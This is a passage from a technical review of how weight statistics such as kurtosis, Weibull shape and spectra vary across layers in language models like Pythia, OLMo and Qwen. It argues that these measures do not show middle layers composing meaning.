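which is a straight line with slope $k$. Ding discards the smallest 10% and the largest 10% of the magnitudes in a matrix, plots the rest in these coordinates and takes the slope of the best-fitting line. Gaussian weights don't lie exactly on a line, but their best-fitting slope is about 1.205. Ding also obtained 1.205 from untrained copies of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. Laplace weights give exactly 1. A lower $k$ means that the middle 80% of magnitudes are more spread out relative to their typical size.

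Applying this procedure to the three altered matrices gives a very different picture from kurtosis.

| Weights | Excess kurtosis | $k$ (middle 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 1.21 |
| Laplace | 3 | 1.00 |
| One weight of 50 standard deviations in a million | 6.2 | 1.21 |
| A tenth of the weights with three times the spread | 5.3 | 1.18 |
| Half the weights with a tenth of the spread | 2.9 | 0.7 |

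The matrix with the highest kurtosis has the same $k$ as a plain Gaussian, because the trim removes its one unusual weight. The matrix with half its weights shrunk has the lowest kurtosis of the three altered ones and by far the lowest $k$. No single Weibull curve fits that matrix well. Ding therefore checks how well each curve fits and, when the fit is poor, treats $k$ as a warning sign rather than a description of the distribution.

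This disagreement also occurs in real models. In one early layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, Ding found that 5,031 of 18,944 neurons had incoming and outgoing weights about ten times smaller than usual. By the mixture formula, shrinking that share of the weights raises excess kurtosis only to about 1.1, which is easy to miss if outlier weights change the kurtosis of other matrices by more. Ding also found that nine matrices with such small weights differed from normal ones by about 70 times the normal variation in $k$, but by only about 3 times the normal variation in kurtosis.

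In models that store the query and key matrices separately, Ding also compared them with the value, output and feed-forward matrices. The gap between the two groups was 1.76 standard deviations in $k$ but only 0.10 in kurtosis. These comparisons favour $k$ partly because they are the tasks Ding uses it for. $k$ would be almost useless for identifying which matrices contain outlier weights, because the trim is meant to remove them.

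The two statistics also don't depend on where each weight is in the matrix. Shuffling the entries at random would leave the kurtosis and $k$ unchanged, but the matrix would no longer perform the computation it was trained to perform.

### Choices that change a depth curve

A depth curve shows one number per layer, but each layer has several matrices and thousands of neurons. Researchers must choose how to reduce these to one number, and the choice can create or hide a trend.

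Pooling all the weights in a layer mixes matrices with different spreads. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the first feed-forward matrix starts with a spread eight times that of the second. Pooling the two before training would give a calculated excess kurtosis of 2.8, although both matrices are Gaussian. By the end of training, the ratio is about 1.14. If both matrices had stayed Gaussian, this change in ratio alone would have lowered the pooled excess kurtosis to about 0.05. If the ratio changed by different amounts in different layers, the pooled excess kurtosis would also vary with depth, even if every matrix stayed Gaussian. Pooling affects $k$ too. In the smallest Pythia model, Ding's pooled fit gave 1.153 just after training began, compared with 1.205 for separate matrices.

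A researcher can pool matrices by accident because of how a model stores them. Pythia keeps each layer's query, key and value matrices in one fused matrix, while many other models store them separately. If the query and key weights had twice the spread of the value weights and all three were Gaussian, the fused matrix would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.7. It is also impossible to tell from a fused score which of the three has changed, so a fair comparison with other models requires splitting the matrix first.

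A layer's vocabulary kurtosis can be summarised by the mean or the median over its neurons. If 990 of a layer's 1,000 neurons score 0 and the other ten score 100, the mean is 1 and the median is 0. Avrahamy and colleagues track the median during training, which describes a typical neuron but can miss a small group of very specialised ones. A mean would include that group, but a few neurons with extreme scores for glitch tokens could raise it just as much.

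A single outlier weight can cause a tall spike in an untrimmed kurtosis curve, while the curve for $k$, which is fitted to trimmed data, stays flat at that layer. The amount of trimming also changes the value of $k$ expected for Gaussian weights, which is 1.205 with the middle 80% of the data, 1.191 with the middle 90% and 1.151 with all of it. When Ding refitted the feed-forward matrices of 12 models without trimming, the typical $k$ fell by about 0.05 in every model. The Gaussian value falls by about the same amount, so the drop was not a sign of heavier tails in the trained weights.

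## How weight statistics change with depth and during training

In the models researchers have measured, weight statistics vary more between types of matrix than between middle and late layers. Feed-forward matrices have nearly the same weight distribution throughout both regions. Query and key matrices differ a great deal from layer to layer, but the position of the unusual layers varies by model. Vocabulary kurtosis has the clearest depth pattern, peaking in the middle of the stack and again at the end.

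### How large the weights are

In 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, an early survey of such statistics. It plotted the norm of each weight matrix, a measure of the matrix's overall size, against depth in the four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The norms of the matrices that write to the residual stream (attention output and second feed-forward) grew from layer to layer. The norms of the matrices that read from it (query, key and first feed-forward) stayed roughly constant, or started out very large and then dropped quickly. The growth was much weaker in the two largest GPT-2 models than in the two smallest.

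A norm describes scale, whereas kurtosis and $k$ describe shape. Doubling every weight in a matrix doubles its norm but leaves kurtosis and $k$ unchanged. The late layers of a small GPT-2 could therefore have writing matrices with much larger norms than those in the middle layers and exactly the same kurtosis.

Conjecture's follow-up post, *Basic facts about language models during training*, studied Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, comparing 142 checkpoints of each at intervals of 1,000 training steps. At every size, the fused query, key and value matrices grew to much larger norms in the final layers than in earlier ones. GPT-2's query and key matrices showed no such growth. The growth in Pythia could come from the value weights, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

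Before a matrix reads from the stream, a normalisation step rescales the stream vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. In Pythia, Conjecture found that these gains usually shrink during training in the first layer and grow in later ones, roughly in order of depth. Multiplying the gains into the reading matrix instead would not change the model's outputs. The norm of the reading matrix alone therefore only partly measures how strongly a layer responds to the stream. Multiplying in the gains could also change the matrix's kurtosis, because unequal gains give its columns unequal spreads.

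Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, measured how much fine-tuning a trained model for a particular task changes each weight. They found that the standard deviation of these changes grows with depth. The weights before fine-tuning need not follow the same trend.

### Gaussian or heavy-tailed?

In its first post, Conjecture described GPT-2's weights as nearly Gaussian, with no notable outliers. A reader replied that an exponential decay fitted some of the published curves better than a Gaussian did. Conjecture accepted the correction in its second post and used Pythia's checkpoints to find out when in training the distribution changes.

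The weights in all the Pythia matrices start with a Gaussian distribution. Conjecture found that the query, key and value weights shifted fairly suddenly to a more logistic distribution at around step 20,000 of about 143,000. The feed-forward weights shifted within the first few thousand steps and had settled by step 20,000. The attention output weights stayed mostly Gaussian throughout, with smaller outliers than the other matrices. The trends in many other quantities, including weight norms, also changed between steps 20,000 and 40,000. Conjecture suspected that the learning-rate schedule was the cause, but a member of the Pythia team replied that those steps come fairly soon after the learning rate peaks and coincide with nothing else notable.

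The trained weights are only approximately logistic. Conjecture compared them with standard distributions and found that none fitted well. Most of the bulk still looked Gaussian, but the extreme tails were heavier than those of a logistic distribution or even a power law.

Si and colleagues argue, by contrast, that trained weights remain Gaussian. They measured nine language, vision and mixed models, including LLaMA-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Their averages, converted to excess kurtosis, range from −0.17 to 0.33, which looks very close to the Gaussian value of 0.

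But they discarded every weight more than three standard deviations from the mean before calculating kurtosis. The right benchmark is therefore −0.17, the kurtosis of a Gaussian trimmed the same way. LLaVA-NeXT matches it to two decimal places, while LLaMA-7B (0.02) and Qwen2.5-32B (0.27) are above it. Those two models also have more weights beyond three standard deviations than a Gaussian does, with 0.49% for LLaMA-7B and 0.64% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian.

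The evidence from Si and colleagues supports a nearly Gaussian bulk, much as Conjecture found, but doesn't rule out heavy tails. Their figures are averages over all layers and matrices, so they don't show how the weight statistics change with depth.

### Feed-forward matrices keep their shape

Ding's single-author study, which has public code and data, provides the most detailed measurements by matrix type. Ding fitted $k$, which describes the shape of the middle 80% of weight magnitudes, in 12 models from seven families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The median $k$ for feed-forward matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204 in every model, just under the Gaussian value of 1.205. A logistic distribution would have a $k$ of about 1.16, so the typical feed-forward matrix is closer to a Gaussian than to a logistic distribution in all 12 models, even though their training ranged from 300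 billion to about 36 trillion tokens.

A median could hide differences between layers, but Ding also reports how much $k$ varies between individual matrices in six of the models. Across their 475 feed-forward matrices, excluding nine anomalous ones in the first layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of $k$ is 0.6% of the mean, or about 0.007. The value of $k$ can therefore differ very little between middle and late layers.

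Excess kurtosis varies much more than $k$ across the same 475 matrices. Its standard deviation is 231% of its mean, presumably because a few matrices have extreme outlier weights that the fit for $k$ leaves out.

The stability of $k$ seems to contradict Conjecture's finding that feed-forward weights in Pythia quickly become more logistic. In Ding's fits, Pythia's feed-forward and attention output matrices end training with median $k$ values between 1.184 and 1.203, down from 1.205 at the start. Most of the change that Conjecture saw was probably in the tails, which Ding's procedure discards.

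The shape is stable even though the weights change a great deal during training. Ding compared the first and last checkpoints of 360 Pythia matrices, including attention matrices. In 347 of them, the total change was larger than the starting matrix. The median cosine similarity between starting and final weights ranged from 0.03 to 0.47 across groups of matrices. These results contradict the explanation suggested in Conjecture's first post, that weights look Gaussian because they stay close to their random starting values.

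In Pythia-160M, the weights were still changing direction in the second half of training. A little over halfway through, their cosine similarity to the final weights was about 0.80 to 0.94. But the median $k$ of the feed-forward and attention output matrices changed by only about 1% over all of training, so whatever these matrices learned had almost no effect on it.

Qwen models are the exception. Ding examined 11 of them and found very low values of $k$ in the early feed-forward matrices of all seven models with 3 billion or more parameters, but not in the four with 1.5 billion. The lowest value in each of the seven was between 0.34 and 0.62. The cause is a second population of very small weights, which in Qwen2.5-7B belong largely to the weakened neurons described earlier. None of the nine models from other families had the anomaly. Extra training on mathematics did not affect whether a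 Qwen model had it.

The anomalous layers are too early to support the compositional account. They are layers 0 to 2 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 1 to 6 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B, using Ding's numbering from 0. From layer 10 onwards, the median $k$ in all 11 models is back between 1.17 and 1.20.

Ding also published a layer-by-layer profile for Pythia-410M, with one fit for each whole layer. $k$ falls with depth and reaches 1.10 in layer 23, the last of 24. The scale of the weights rises slightly and is highest in layers 16 to 23. The largest scale is about 1.22 times the smallest. The pooled statistic does differ between middle and late layers, but each fit pools matrices with different spreads, so we can't tell from the profile whether one type of matrix becomes less Gaussian with depth or the mixture changes.

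### Query and key matrices depart from it

Query and key matrices behave differently, and the size of the difference depends on the model. In standard multi-head attention, a layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own query and key weights. In grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several query heads share one set of key weights (four in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B).

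| Attention design | Models | Median $k$ of query and key weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for every head | OLMo-1-7B, OLMo-2-7B | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| Grouped queries | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-8B | 1.10 to 1.16 |
| Separate keys, but stored with queries and values in one matrix | Five Pythia models | 1.05 to 1.18 (whole fused matrix) |

The gap between the first two rows is large, but both models in the first row are from the OLMo family. They differ from the others in training data and many design choices besides attention. Ding treats the link with attention design as a correlation and says that testing it would require training models that differ only in that design.

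In OLMo-1-7B, the low values are mainly in layers 7 to 28 of 32, where $k$ is below 1.0 for the query weights, the key weights or both. These layers span relative depths of 0.22 to 0.88, which include the whole middle third and much of the late part. The most unusual distributions form two clusters, one mostly in the middle (layers 8 to 17) and one in the late layers (23 to 27). The attention output matrices in the middle layers also have an unusually low median $k$ of about 1.04. In Pythia, by contrast, the attention output matrices stay close to the Gaussian value, as Conjecture also found.

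The most extreme matrices in OLMo-2-7B, a separate-head model, are near the bottom of the stack. The query matrix in layer 0 has a $k$ of 0.28 and the key matrix in layer 2 has a $k$ of 0.25. Very low values of $k$ therefore aren't specific to the middle layers. OLMo-2-7B could still have a milder effect in its middle layers, as it should if low values there are a general feature of separate-head models.

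Ding calls these distributions heavy-tailed. On a logarithmic scale, however, the extra tail in OLMo-1-7B consists of very small weights, many as small as 0.00001. Such weights alone can produce a low $k$, so a low $k$ in these matrices is not evidence of strong, specialised connections.

Timing is harder to establish, because the models with separately stored queries and keys don't have the same set of published checkpoints as Pythia. Among the fused Pythia matrices, $k$ tends to fall further in models with a larger training budget, which Ding defines as the number of steps times the peak learning rate times the strength of weight decay. (Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training.) The pattern isn't exact, since the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models have the same budget but their values of $k$ differ by 0.03. Model size also changes with the budget.

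### Outlier weights

Ding found outlier weights in all eight models for which individual layers were available. The table ranks the models by the highest excess kurtosis of any layer. It also gives the ratio of a layer's largest weight to the 99th percentile of its weights.

| Model | Layers | Highest excess kurtosis | Largest weight ÷ 99th percentile, most extreme layer | Same ratio, median layer |
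|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1-7B | 32 | 445.9 | 107.2 | 27.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 257.1 | 19.6 | 8.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 196.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 104.2 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46.9 | 23.7 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 27.7 | 31.4 | 8.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 21.8 | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 17.3 |

Most layers have an excess kurtosis of roughly 4 to 10, so the peak values in the table are rare. Ding doesn't give the depth of the layers with those peaks, so the table is not evidence for or against a difference between middle and late layers.

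A model's most extreme weight and its peak kurtosis are not closely related. Qwen3-8B has a more extreme largest weight than any Pythia model, but the lowest peak kurtosis of all eight models. Matrix size may explain part of the contrast with the smallest Pythia models, because a single weight affects kurtosis more in a small matrix. The highest kurtosis values may also come from many outliers together.

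Pythia-410M illustrates the second possibility. If its weights are otherwise roughly Gaussian, its largest outlier is about 50 standard deviations from the mean. In the earlier example, one such weight in a million gave an excess kurtosis of about 6, far short of 257. Reaching 257 would take more than 50 such weights per million, or groups of weights with very unequal spreads.

Outlier weights form during training. Ding found no outliers at step 1 in the combined feed-forward and attention output weights of Pythia-70M. By step 5,000 one weight had grown to about 1.0, nearly ten times the 99th percentile. By the end of training it had reached 1.2, more than 14 times the 99th percentile, while the bulk of the distribution kept its shape.

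The activations have a clearer depth pattern than the weights. Conjecture tracked the largest absolute value in Pythia's residual stream and found it was low in the first two layers, high through most of the stack and low again in the last few layers. An early layer's output persists until a later layer cancels it, so the value can stay high through the middle layers without any special processing there.

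### Singular values

Conjecture also measured the spectra of GPT-2's weight matrices in its first post. Plotted against their rank, the singular values followed an approximate power law in every layer, with a sharp drop at the end. A random Gaussian matrix has a very different spectrum, even though the individual weights in the same models look close to Gaussian. Most layers had almost the same spectrum. Where the singular values did change consistently with depth, they rose in some matrices and fell in others.

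In Pythia, the feed-forward matrices had developed a power-law spectrum by the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, and changed little after that. The attention output spectra stayed close to those of random matrices throughout training. In some layers, the fused query, key and value matrices developed a few very large singular values and a heavier tail than in the other layers, and this continued late into training. The affected layers differed between model sizes, and Conjecture found no consistent pattern. The models were all trained on the same data in the same order, so the text alone doesn't seem to determine which layers become heavy-tailed.

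Some training methods use spectral differences within a model. AlphaDecay, a 2025 method that Ding describes, sets each module's weight decay strength according to how heavy the module's spectral tail is. This requires tails to differ between modules, but they don't have to change systematically with depth.

Conjecture's post also examined what the singular vectors represent, by listing the 20 tokens most closely related to each of the top 30 in a matrix. It compared the lists at each checkpoint with those at the end of training. The lists were uninterpretable early on and stayed that way long after the weights had taken on their final distribution. They came to resemble the final lists only late in training.

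### Vocabulary kurtosis peaks in the middle and at the end

Vocabulary kurtosis depends on which tokens a neuron promotes, so it is more closely related to meaning than the other statistics. Avrahamy and colleagues calculated it for the outgoing weights of feed-forward neurons in OLMo-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and took the median for each layer. In the trained model, the medians were highest around layers 15 to 20 (0.47 to 0.63) and in the final layers.

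Avrahamy and colleagues repeated the calculation at checkpoints covering 4 trillion tokens of training. The median started near 0, rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. The model therefore learned the depth pattern. They also plotted one trained model from each of several other families, and report a consistent pattern, with the strongest values in the middle-to-late layers and those near the output.

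High vocabulary kurtosis can't identify middle layers, because the final layers have it too. The cut-off between middle and late layers also matters, because the first peak ends just before it. An average over all the late layers would combine the high values in the last few with the lower values in the layers before them.

The low values in early layers are also hard to interpret. A neuron in layer 3 might write something very specific in a form that only later layers convert into tokens, and still get a low score. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers 18 and 22 for their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B because the stream is most closely aligned with the unembedding matrix in the middle-to-late layers. Part of the rise with depth may reflect this alignment.

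They used "concept vectors" to test whether high kurtosis is a sign of a clear concept. These are neurons that Hong and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Each one strongly promotes tokens related to one concept, and removing it makes the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept. The median concept vector had higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

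This statistical difference is clear, but it has limits as evidence. Concept vectors stand out partly because their vocabulary scores form coherent patterns, and kurtosis summarises those same scores. Also, in a layer of 10,000 neurons, about 1,000 would have higher kurtosis than a concept vector at the 90th percentile. If concept vectors are rare, most neurons with high vocabulary kurtosis are not concept vectors.

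Avrahamy and colleagues went on to look for separate concepts within single neurons. For each weight vector $w$, they found up to 50 nearby directions with high vocabulary kurtosis and then removed them one at a time. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the altered weight vector is

$$w' = w - (w \cdot v)\,v$$

and the neuron's response to a stream vector $x$ changes from $w \cdot x$ to $w \cdot x - (w \cdot v)(v \cdot x)$.

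For incoming weights, each of the 1,000 inputs that activated a neuron most strongly was assigned to the direction it matched best. Removing a direction reduced the neuron's activation to nearly 0 on the inputs assigned to it and left its activation on other inputs almost unchanged. Part of this result follows from the formula, because removing a direction removes a term proportional to $v \cdot x$, which is high for the inputs assigned to that direction.

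The test of outgoing weights is more convincing. A neuron's weight vector was inserted into the model in place of a word, and the model generated text from it. Removing one direction from the vector made that direction's 50 top tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the text on average. Removing a different direction from the same neuron made those tokens 14% to 24% more frequent. These results indicate that high-kurtosis directions can carry separate pieces of a neuron's output, but they don't show that the neuron combines the pieces into a larger meaning.

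If the depth curve reflects how much usable structure each layer has, the method should work best where vocabulary kurtosis is highest. Avrahamy and colleagues tested this with written descriptions of the incoming directions. A direction passed if texts matching its description activated the neuron more than unrelated texts did.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, 50% of directions passed in layer 4 (relative depth 0.13), 71% in layer 18 (0.56) and 58% in layer 22 (0.69). In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, 47% passed in layer 2 (0.08), 46% in layer 18 (0.69) and 43% in layer 24 (0.92). All of these rates are well above the roughly 20% to 25% expected by chance, but only Llama's is higher in the middle layers. A second test, run on both models, measured how well the descriptions matched the inputs that activated a neuron. Gemma scored 56% in layer 4 and 60% in layer 18, again a small difference.

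### Middle and late layers compared

The table lists each statistic separately, because a difference in one is not a replication of a difference in another.

| Statistic | Matrices and models | Middle compared with late layers | Does it hold elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Writing matrices, GPT-2 small and medium | Larger in late layers | Much weaker in GPT-2 large and XL |
| Norm | Fused query, key and value matrices, Pythia | Largest in the final layers | At all Pythia sizes tested; GPT-2's query and key matrices don't grow |
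| $k$ | Feed-forward matrices, six models | Almost no difference | Medians in 12 models are all close to the Gaussian value |
| $k$ | Query and key matrices, OLMo-1-7B | Low in both, in clusters | Lowest values in OLMo-2-7B are in layers 0 and 2 |
| $k$, fitted to whole layers | Pythia-410M | Lower towards the end | Profile for one model, and pooling affects it |
| Highest element-wise kurtosis | Eight models | Unknown, since Ding gives no depths | All eight models have outlier weights |
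| Tail of the weight spectrum | Fused query, key and value matrices, Pythia | Heavier in some layers | The layers change with model size |
| Vocabulary kurtosis | Outgoing feed-forward weights, OLMo-2-7B | High around layers 15 to 20 and again at the end | Similar in one model from each of several other families |

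## From weight kurtosis to composition

Measurements of weight kurtosis across layers can support the compositional account only with further assumptions about what kurtosis means. The argument below is a reconstruction from claims that researchers make separately about weights, neurons and layers.

1. Kurtosis differs systematically between middle and late layers.
2. The difference reflects how many separate things a weight vector combines, with lower kurtosis meaning more of them.
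3. Combining many things is composing meaning.

If kurtosis is also lower in the middle layers, it follows that the middle layers compose meaning.

Avrahamy and colleagues come close to this argument when they suggest that neurons with low vocabulary kurtosis may be "composed of multiple high-kurtosis (monosemantic) directions". A monosemantic direction stands for a single concept. They use the idea to decompose neurons and draw no conclusion about the meanings of phrases. "Composed of" here means "made up of", and the argument from kurtosis to composition works only if that is the same thing as semantic composition.

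The claim about depth holds for only some statistics. The shape of the feed-forward weights barely changes between middle and late layers, while vocabulary kurtosis peaks once in the middle and again at the end. Anyone making the argument therefore has to use vocabulary kurtosis throughout, and can't take the depth difference from one statistic and the interpretation from another.

### What adding parts does to kurtosis

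The claim that kurtosis falls as a weight vector combines more parts has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose a neuron's outgoing weight vector is the sum of $n$ parts, each of which promotes the tokens of one concept. The neuron's score for any token is then the sum of the scores from its parts. Let $X_i$ be the score that part $i$ gives a randomly chosen token. Assume that the $X_i$ are independent, with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa$.

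The variance of the sum $S$ is $n\sigma^2$. In the expansion of $S^4$, every term with an odd power of some $X_i$ averages to zero. That leaves $n$ terms of the form $X_i^4$, which average $(\kappa+3)\sigma^4$ each, and $3n(n-1)$ terms of the form $X_i^2X_j^2$, which average $\sigma^4$ each. So

$$E[S^4] = n(\kappa+3)\sigma^4 + 3n(n-1)\sigma^4 = n\kappa\sigma^4 + 3n^2\sigma^4$$

Dividing by the squared variance, $n^2\sigma^4$, and subtracting 3 gives

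$$\kappa_S = \frac{\kappa}{n}$$

If each part has an excess kurtosis of 60, two parts together have 30 and ten parts have 6.

The rule changes if the parts have unequal variances. If part $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the total variance, the excess kurtosis of the sum is $\sum_i p_i^2\kappa_i$. For example, if a neuron combines ten parts that each have an excess kurtosis of 60, and one part supplies 90% of the variance while the others split the rest equally, the result is about 49. With equal variances it would be 6, and with only one part it would be 60.

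The one-over-$n$ rule assumes that the parts' scores are independent, which may not hold for related concepts. In a neuron for guide dogs, a part for dogs and a part for helping blind people might both give high scores to the same tokens, such as "harness". In the extreme case, ten parts with identical scores add up to a vector with an excess kurtosis of 60, the same as for a single part. The rule therefore works best for unrelated concepts, which are the least likely to form a larger meaning.

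Estimating a neuron's number of parts from its kurtosis also requires knowing the kurtosis of the parts. The typical neuron in layers 15 to 20 of OLMo-2-7B has a vocabulary kurtosis of about 0.5. That could come from one part with a kurtosis of 0.5, ten parts with a kurtosis of 5 each, or a hundred parts with a kurtosis of 50 each.

The rule is usually uninformative for element-wise kurtosis. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the coordinates of a random direction already look Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis near 0. The sum of ten such directions also has an excess kurtosis near 0. The number of parts could affect element-wise kurtosis only if each part had a few very large coordinates, which would make the model's axes special.

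### Several explanations for one score

Very different neurons can get the same score even for vocabulary kurtosis. In this table, each concept alone has an excess kurtosis of 60, and where there are several concepts, they are independent and equally strong.

| What the weight vector contains | Excess kurtosis of its vocabulary scores |
|---|---|
| One concept | 60 |
| Ten concepts that belong to one larger meaning | 6 |
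| Ten unrelated concepts | 6 |
| One concept with about 32% of the variance, and Gaussian noise | 6 |
| Untrained Gaussian noise | About 0 |

The fourth row follows from the formula for unequal parts, since $60 \times 0.32^2$ is about 6. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the argument, because if lower kurtosis meant more composition, an untrained network would compose best. In OLMo-2-7B, vocabulary kurtosis did start near zero and rise during training.

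A neuron can also have low vocabulary kurtosis because its function is largely unrelated to particular tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such components, including neurons that regulate the model's confidence or process word positions.

One of their examples, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, shows how mixed a real neuron can be. A neuron's activation in Gemma can be negative, which reverses the sign of everything the neuron writes to the residual stream. This neuron's activation is positive on technical text about negation and polarity, such as comparison operators in C code. It then promotes words like "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and the symbols that close a block of code. Its activation is negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

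The words "wasn't" and "until" belong together, because "it wasn't until 1817" means something that neither word means alone. Dashes and closing brackets don't seem to form a larger meaning with "negative". A single kurtosis score for the neuron can't distinguish a mix that forms a larger meaning from one that doesn't.

Avrahamy and colleagues have good evidence that neurons contain hidden parts. When they repeated their search on 50 neurons from different random starting points, the matched directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97% of the directions' top tokens were outside the neuron's own top 200, so the search was not just reordering tokens that were already prominent.

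But this doesn't establish that neurons with lower kurtosis have more parts. The search ran for 50 rounds on every neuron and did not estimate how many concepts each one had. It also rewards directions for being close to the original weight vector, so the directions overlap. In the best setting, the mean absolute cosine similarity between two directions from the same neuron was about 0.22. Counting the directions would therefore not give the $n$ in the formula.

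### Mixing and composing

Even if someone found a way to count the concepts in a weight vector, neither mixing concepts nor composing them would imply the other.

Mixing isn't enough for composition because a neuron's outgoing weights are fixed after training. The input determines only the sign and strength with which the neuron adds them to the residual stream. A neuron that mixes "dog", "teeth" and "man" adds the same mixture for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", unless its activation differs. A model also needs attention and the neurons' incoming weights to represent the difference between the two sentences.

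Composition also doesn't require mixing. A neuron might respond only when attention has brought "guide" to the position of "dog", and then promote a few tokens such as "harness" and "handler". It would directly help compose "guide dog", yet its outgoing weights would have high vocabulary kurtosis. A model could also use a hundred neurons that each write one clear property of guide dogs. These properties would combine in the residual stream, so no single weight vector would need to mix them.

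Composition can raise kurtosis. Suppose one concept promotes 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary equally and leaves the rest at zero. Another concept does the same for its own 1,000 tokens, and the two lists share ten, as independent lists would on average. Each concept has an excess kurtosis of about 95. A neuron that adds the two concepts has an excess kurtosis of about 48, as the one-over-$n$ rule predicts, while a neuron that promotes only the ten shared tokens has one of about 10,000. The neuron that promotes only the shared tokens is the better model of composition for a phrase like "red apple", which picks out things that are both red and apples.

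### High or low?

The compositional account therefore yields no agreed prediction about the sign of the difference. One might expect low kurtosis in the layers that compose if composition means mixing, or high kurtosis if it means arriving at a specific meaning. One might also expect low kurtosis where the model combines the parts and high kurtosis a few layers later, once the result is ready.

The measured kurtosis curve for OLMo-2-7B is evidence against the mixing version. If low kurtosis indicated composition, the layers around the middle peak would be among the least likely to compose, and early layers would be better candidates.

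High kurtosis is not clear evidence of composition either, since the final layers also have high values. Those layers could have high kurtosis because they have to promote particular next tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues cite earlier work that links high-kurtosis neurons in the middle-to-late layers to "prediction ensembling", a stage in which many neurons jointly determine the next token. Preparing a prediction might therefore explain part of the middle peak as well as the final one.

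If an account fits a kurtosis difference in either direction, neither result supports it. For kurtosis to test the account, an advocate would have to specify the statistic, the type of matrix and the direction of the difference before looking at the curve.

### Other causes of depth patterns

Weight statistics can also vary with depth for reasons unrelated to meaning. None of the explanations below has conclusive evidence, but several have at least as much as the compositional explanation.

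#### Paths through the network

Conjecture's *Addendum*, a follow-up to its post on Pythia's training, offers an explanation based on architecture. Imagine a network with two layers, each of which multiplies the stream by a random Gaussian matrix and adds the result back. With matrices $A$ and $B$, an input $x$ becomes

$$(I+B)(I+A)x = x + Ax + Bx + BAx$$

The four terms correspond to four paths: around both layers, through only the first, through only the second, and through both. Every extra layer doubles the number of paths. Sums of independent Gaussian variables are Gaussian, but products are not, so the longer paths make the total less Gaussian.

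Conjecture simulated this process and compared the results with the singular values of trained Pythia matrices. The two looked similar, especially when the simulated network had about 10 to 20 layers (the trained model had 16). Conjecture suggested that the architecture, more than the training text, might determine the weights' final distribution. But the simulation doesn't explain why training would make one weight matrix resemble a sum over many paths.

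The hypothesis predicts that weights should be more Gaussian in later layers, because fewer layers separate them from the output. In Pythia 1.3B, this was roughly true of the output matrices (attention output and second feed-forward), but the distributions of the input matrices either stayed about the same or developed even heavier tails towards the end of the stack. Conjecture had no explanation for the difference.

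Within the same late layers, some matrices were becoming more Gaussian and others less. This partly contradicts the path hypothesis and is also a problem for any account that assigns one function to a whole layer. But the comparison covered only one model and relied on judging histograms by eye.

The histograms also showed singular values, so the result doesn't apply to element-wise kurtosis. The product of two independent Gaussian variables has an excess kurtosis of 6. But each entry of $BA$ is a sum of $d$ such products, where $d$ is the width of the stream, so by the one-over-$n$ rule its excess kurtosis is $6/d$, or 0.006 for a width of 1,000. Multiplying random matrices can change the spectrum a lot while leaving the individual entries almost perfectly Gaussian.

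Conjecture also compared Pythia models trained on text with and without duplicate documents removed. Almost all the qualitative patterns were the same, and in the feed-forward matrices, particular layers often changed at similar times in both models. The patterns are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But the two models learned from much the same text, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture from those of language.

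#### The optimiser

At every training step, Adam changes each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient and $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. Each weight has its own $v$, so each gets its own effective learning rate. Raising $\epsilon$ makes those rates more alike.

He and colleagues tested how such choices affect activation kurtosis in a model with 125 million parameters. Their measure, which has a minimum of 1, averaged 61.4 across layers with Adam and a high learning rate. Raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced the average to 43.6. Replacing Adam with SOAP, which makes Adam-style updates along a rotated set of axes that it adjusts during training, reduced it to 5.1. The SOAP model also predicted text better, with a perplexity of 14.80 compared with 15.40 for the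 Adam model, which is some evidence against treating high activation kurtosis as a sign of better language processing.

They also found a depth pattern that seems to come from how signals pass through the stack. For $n$ input vectors $x_\alpha$ with $d$ coordinates each, scaled so that the mean squared coordinate is 1, their kurtosis measure $K$ satisfies

$$n^2 d\,K + \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta)^2$$

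where $C_{ij}$ is the sum over inputs of coordinate $i$ times coordinate $j$. If the vectors for different inputs all point in similar directions, the right-hand side is large, and $K$ has room to grow. It doesn't have to, because the $C_{ij}$ terms can grow instead. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis during training was layer 2, where $K$ rose above 1,000. The average cosine similarity between inputs also peaked there, at over 0.8. Reducing the size of what each layer adds to the stream made the inputs less alike and the outliers smaller.

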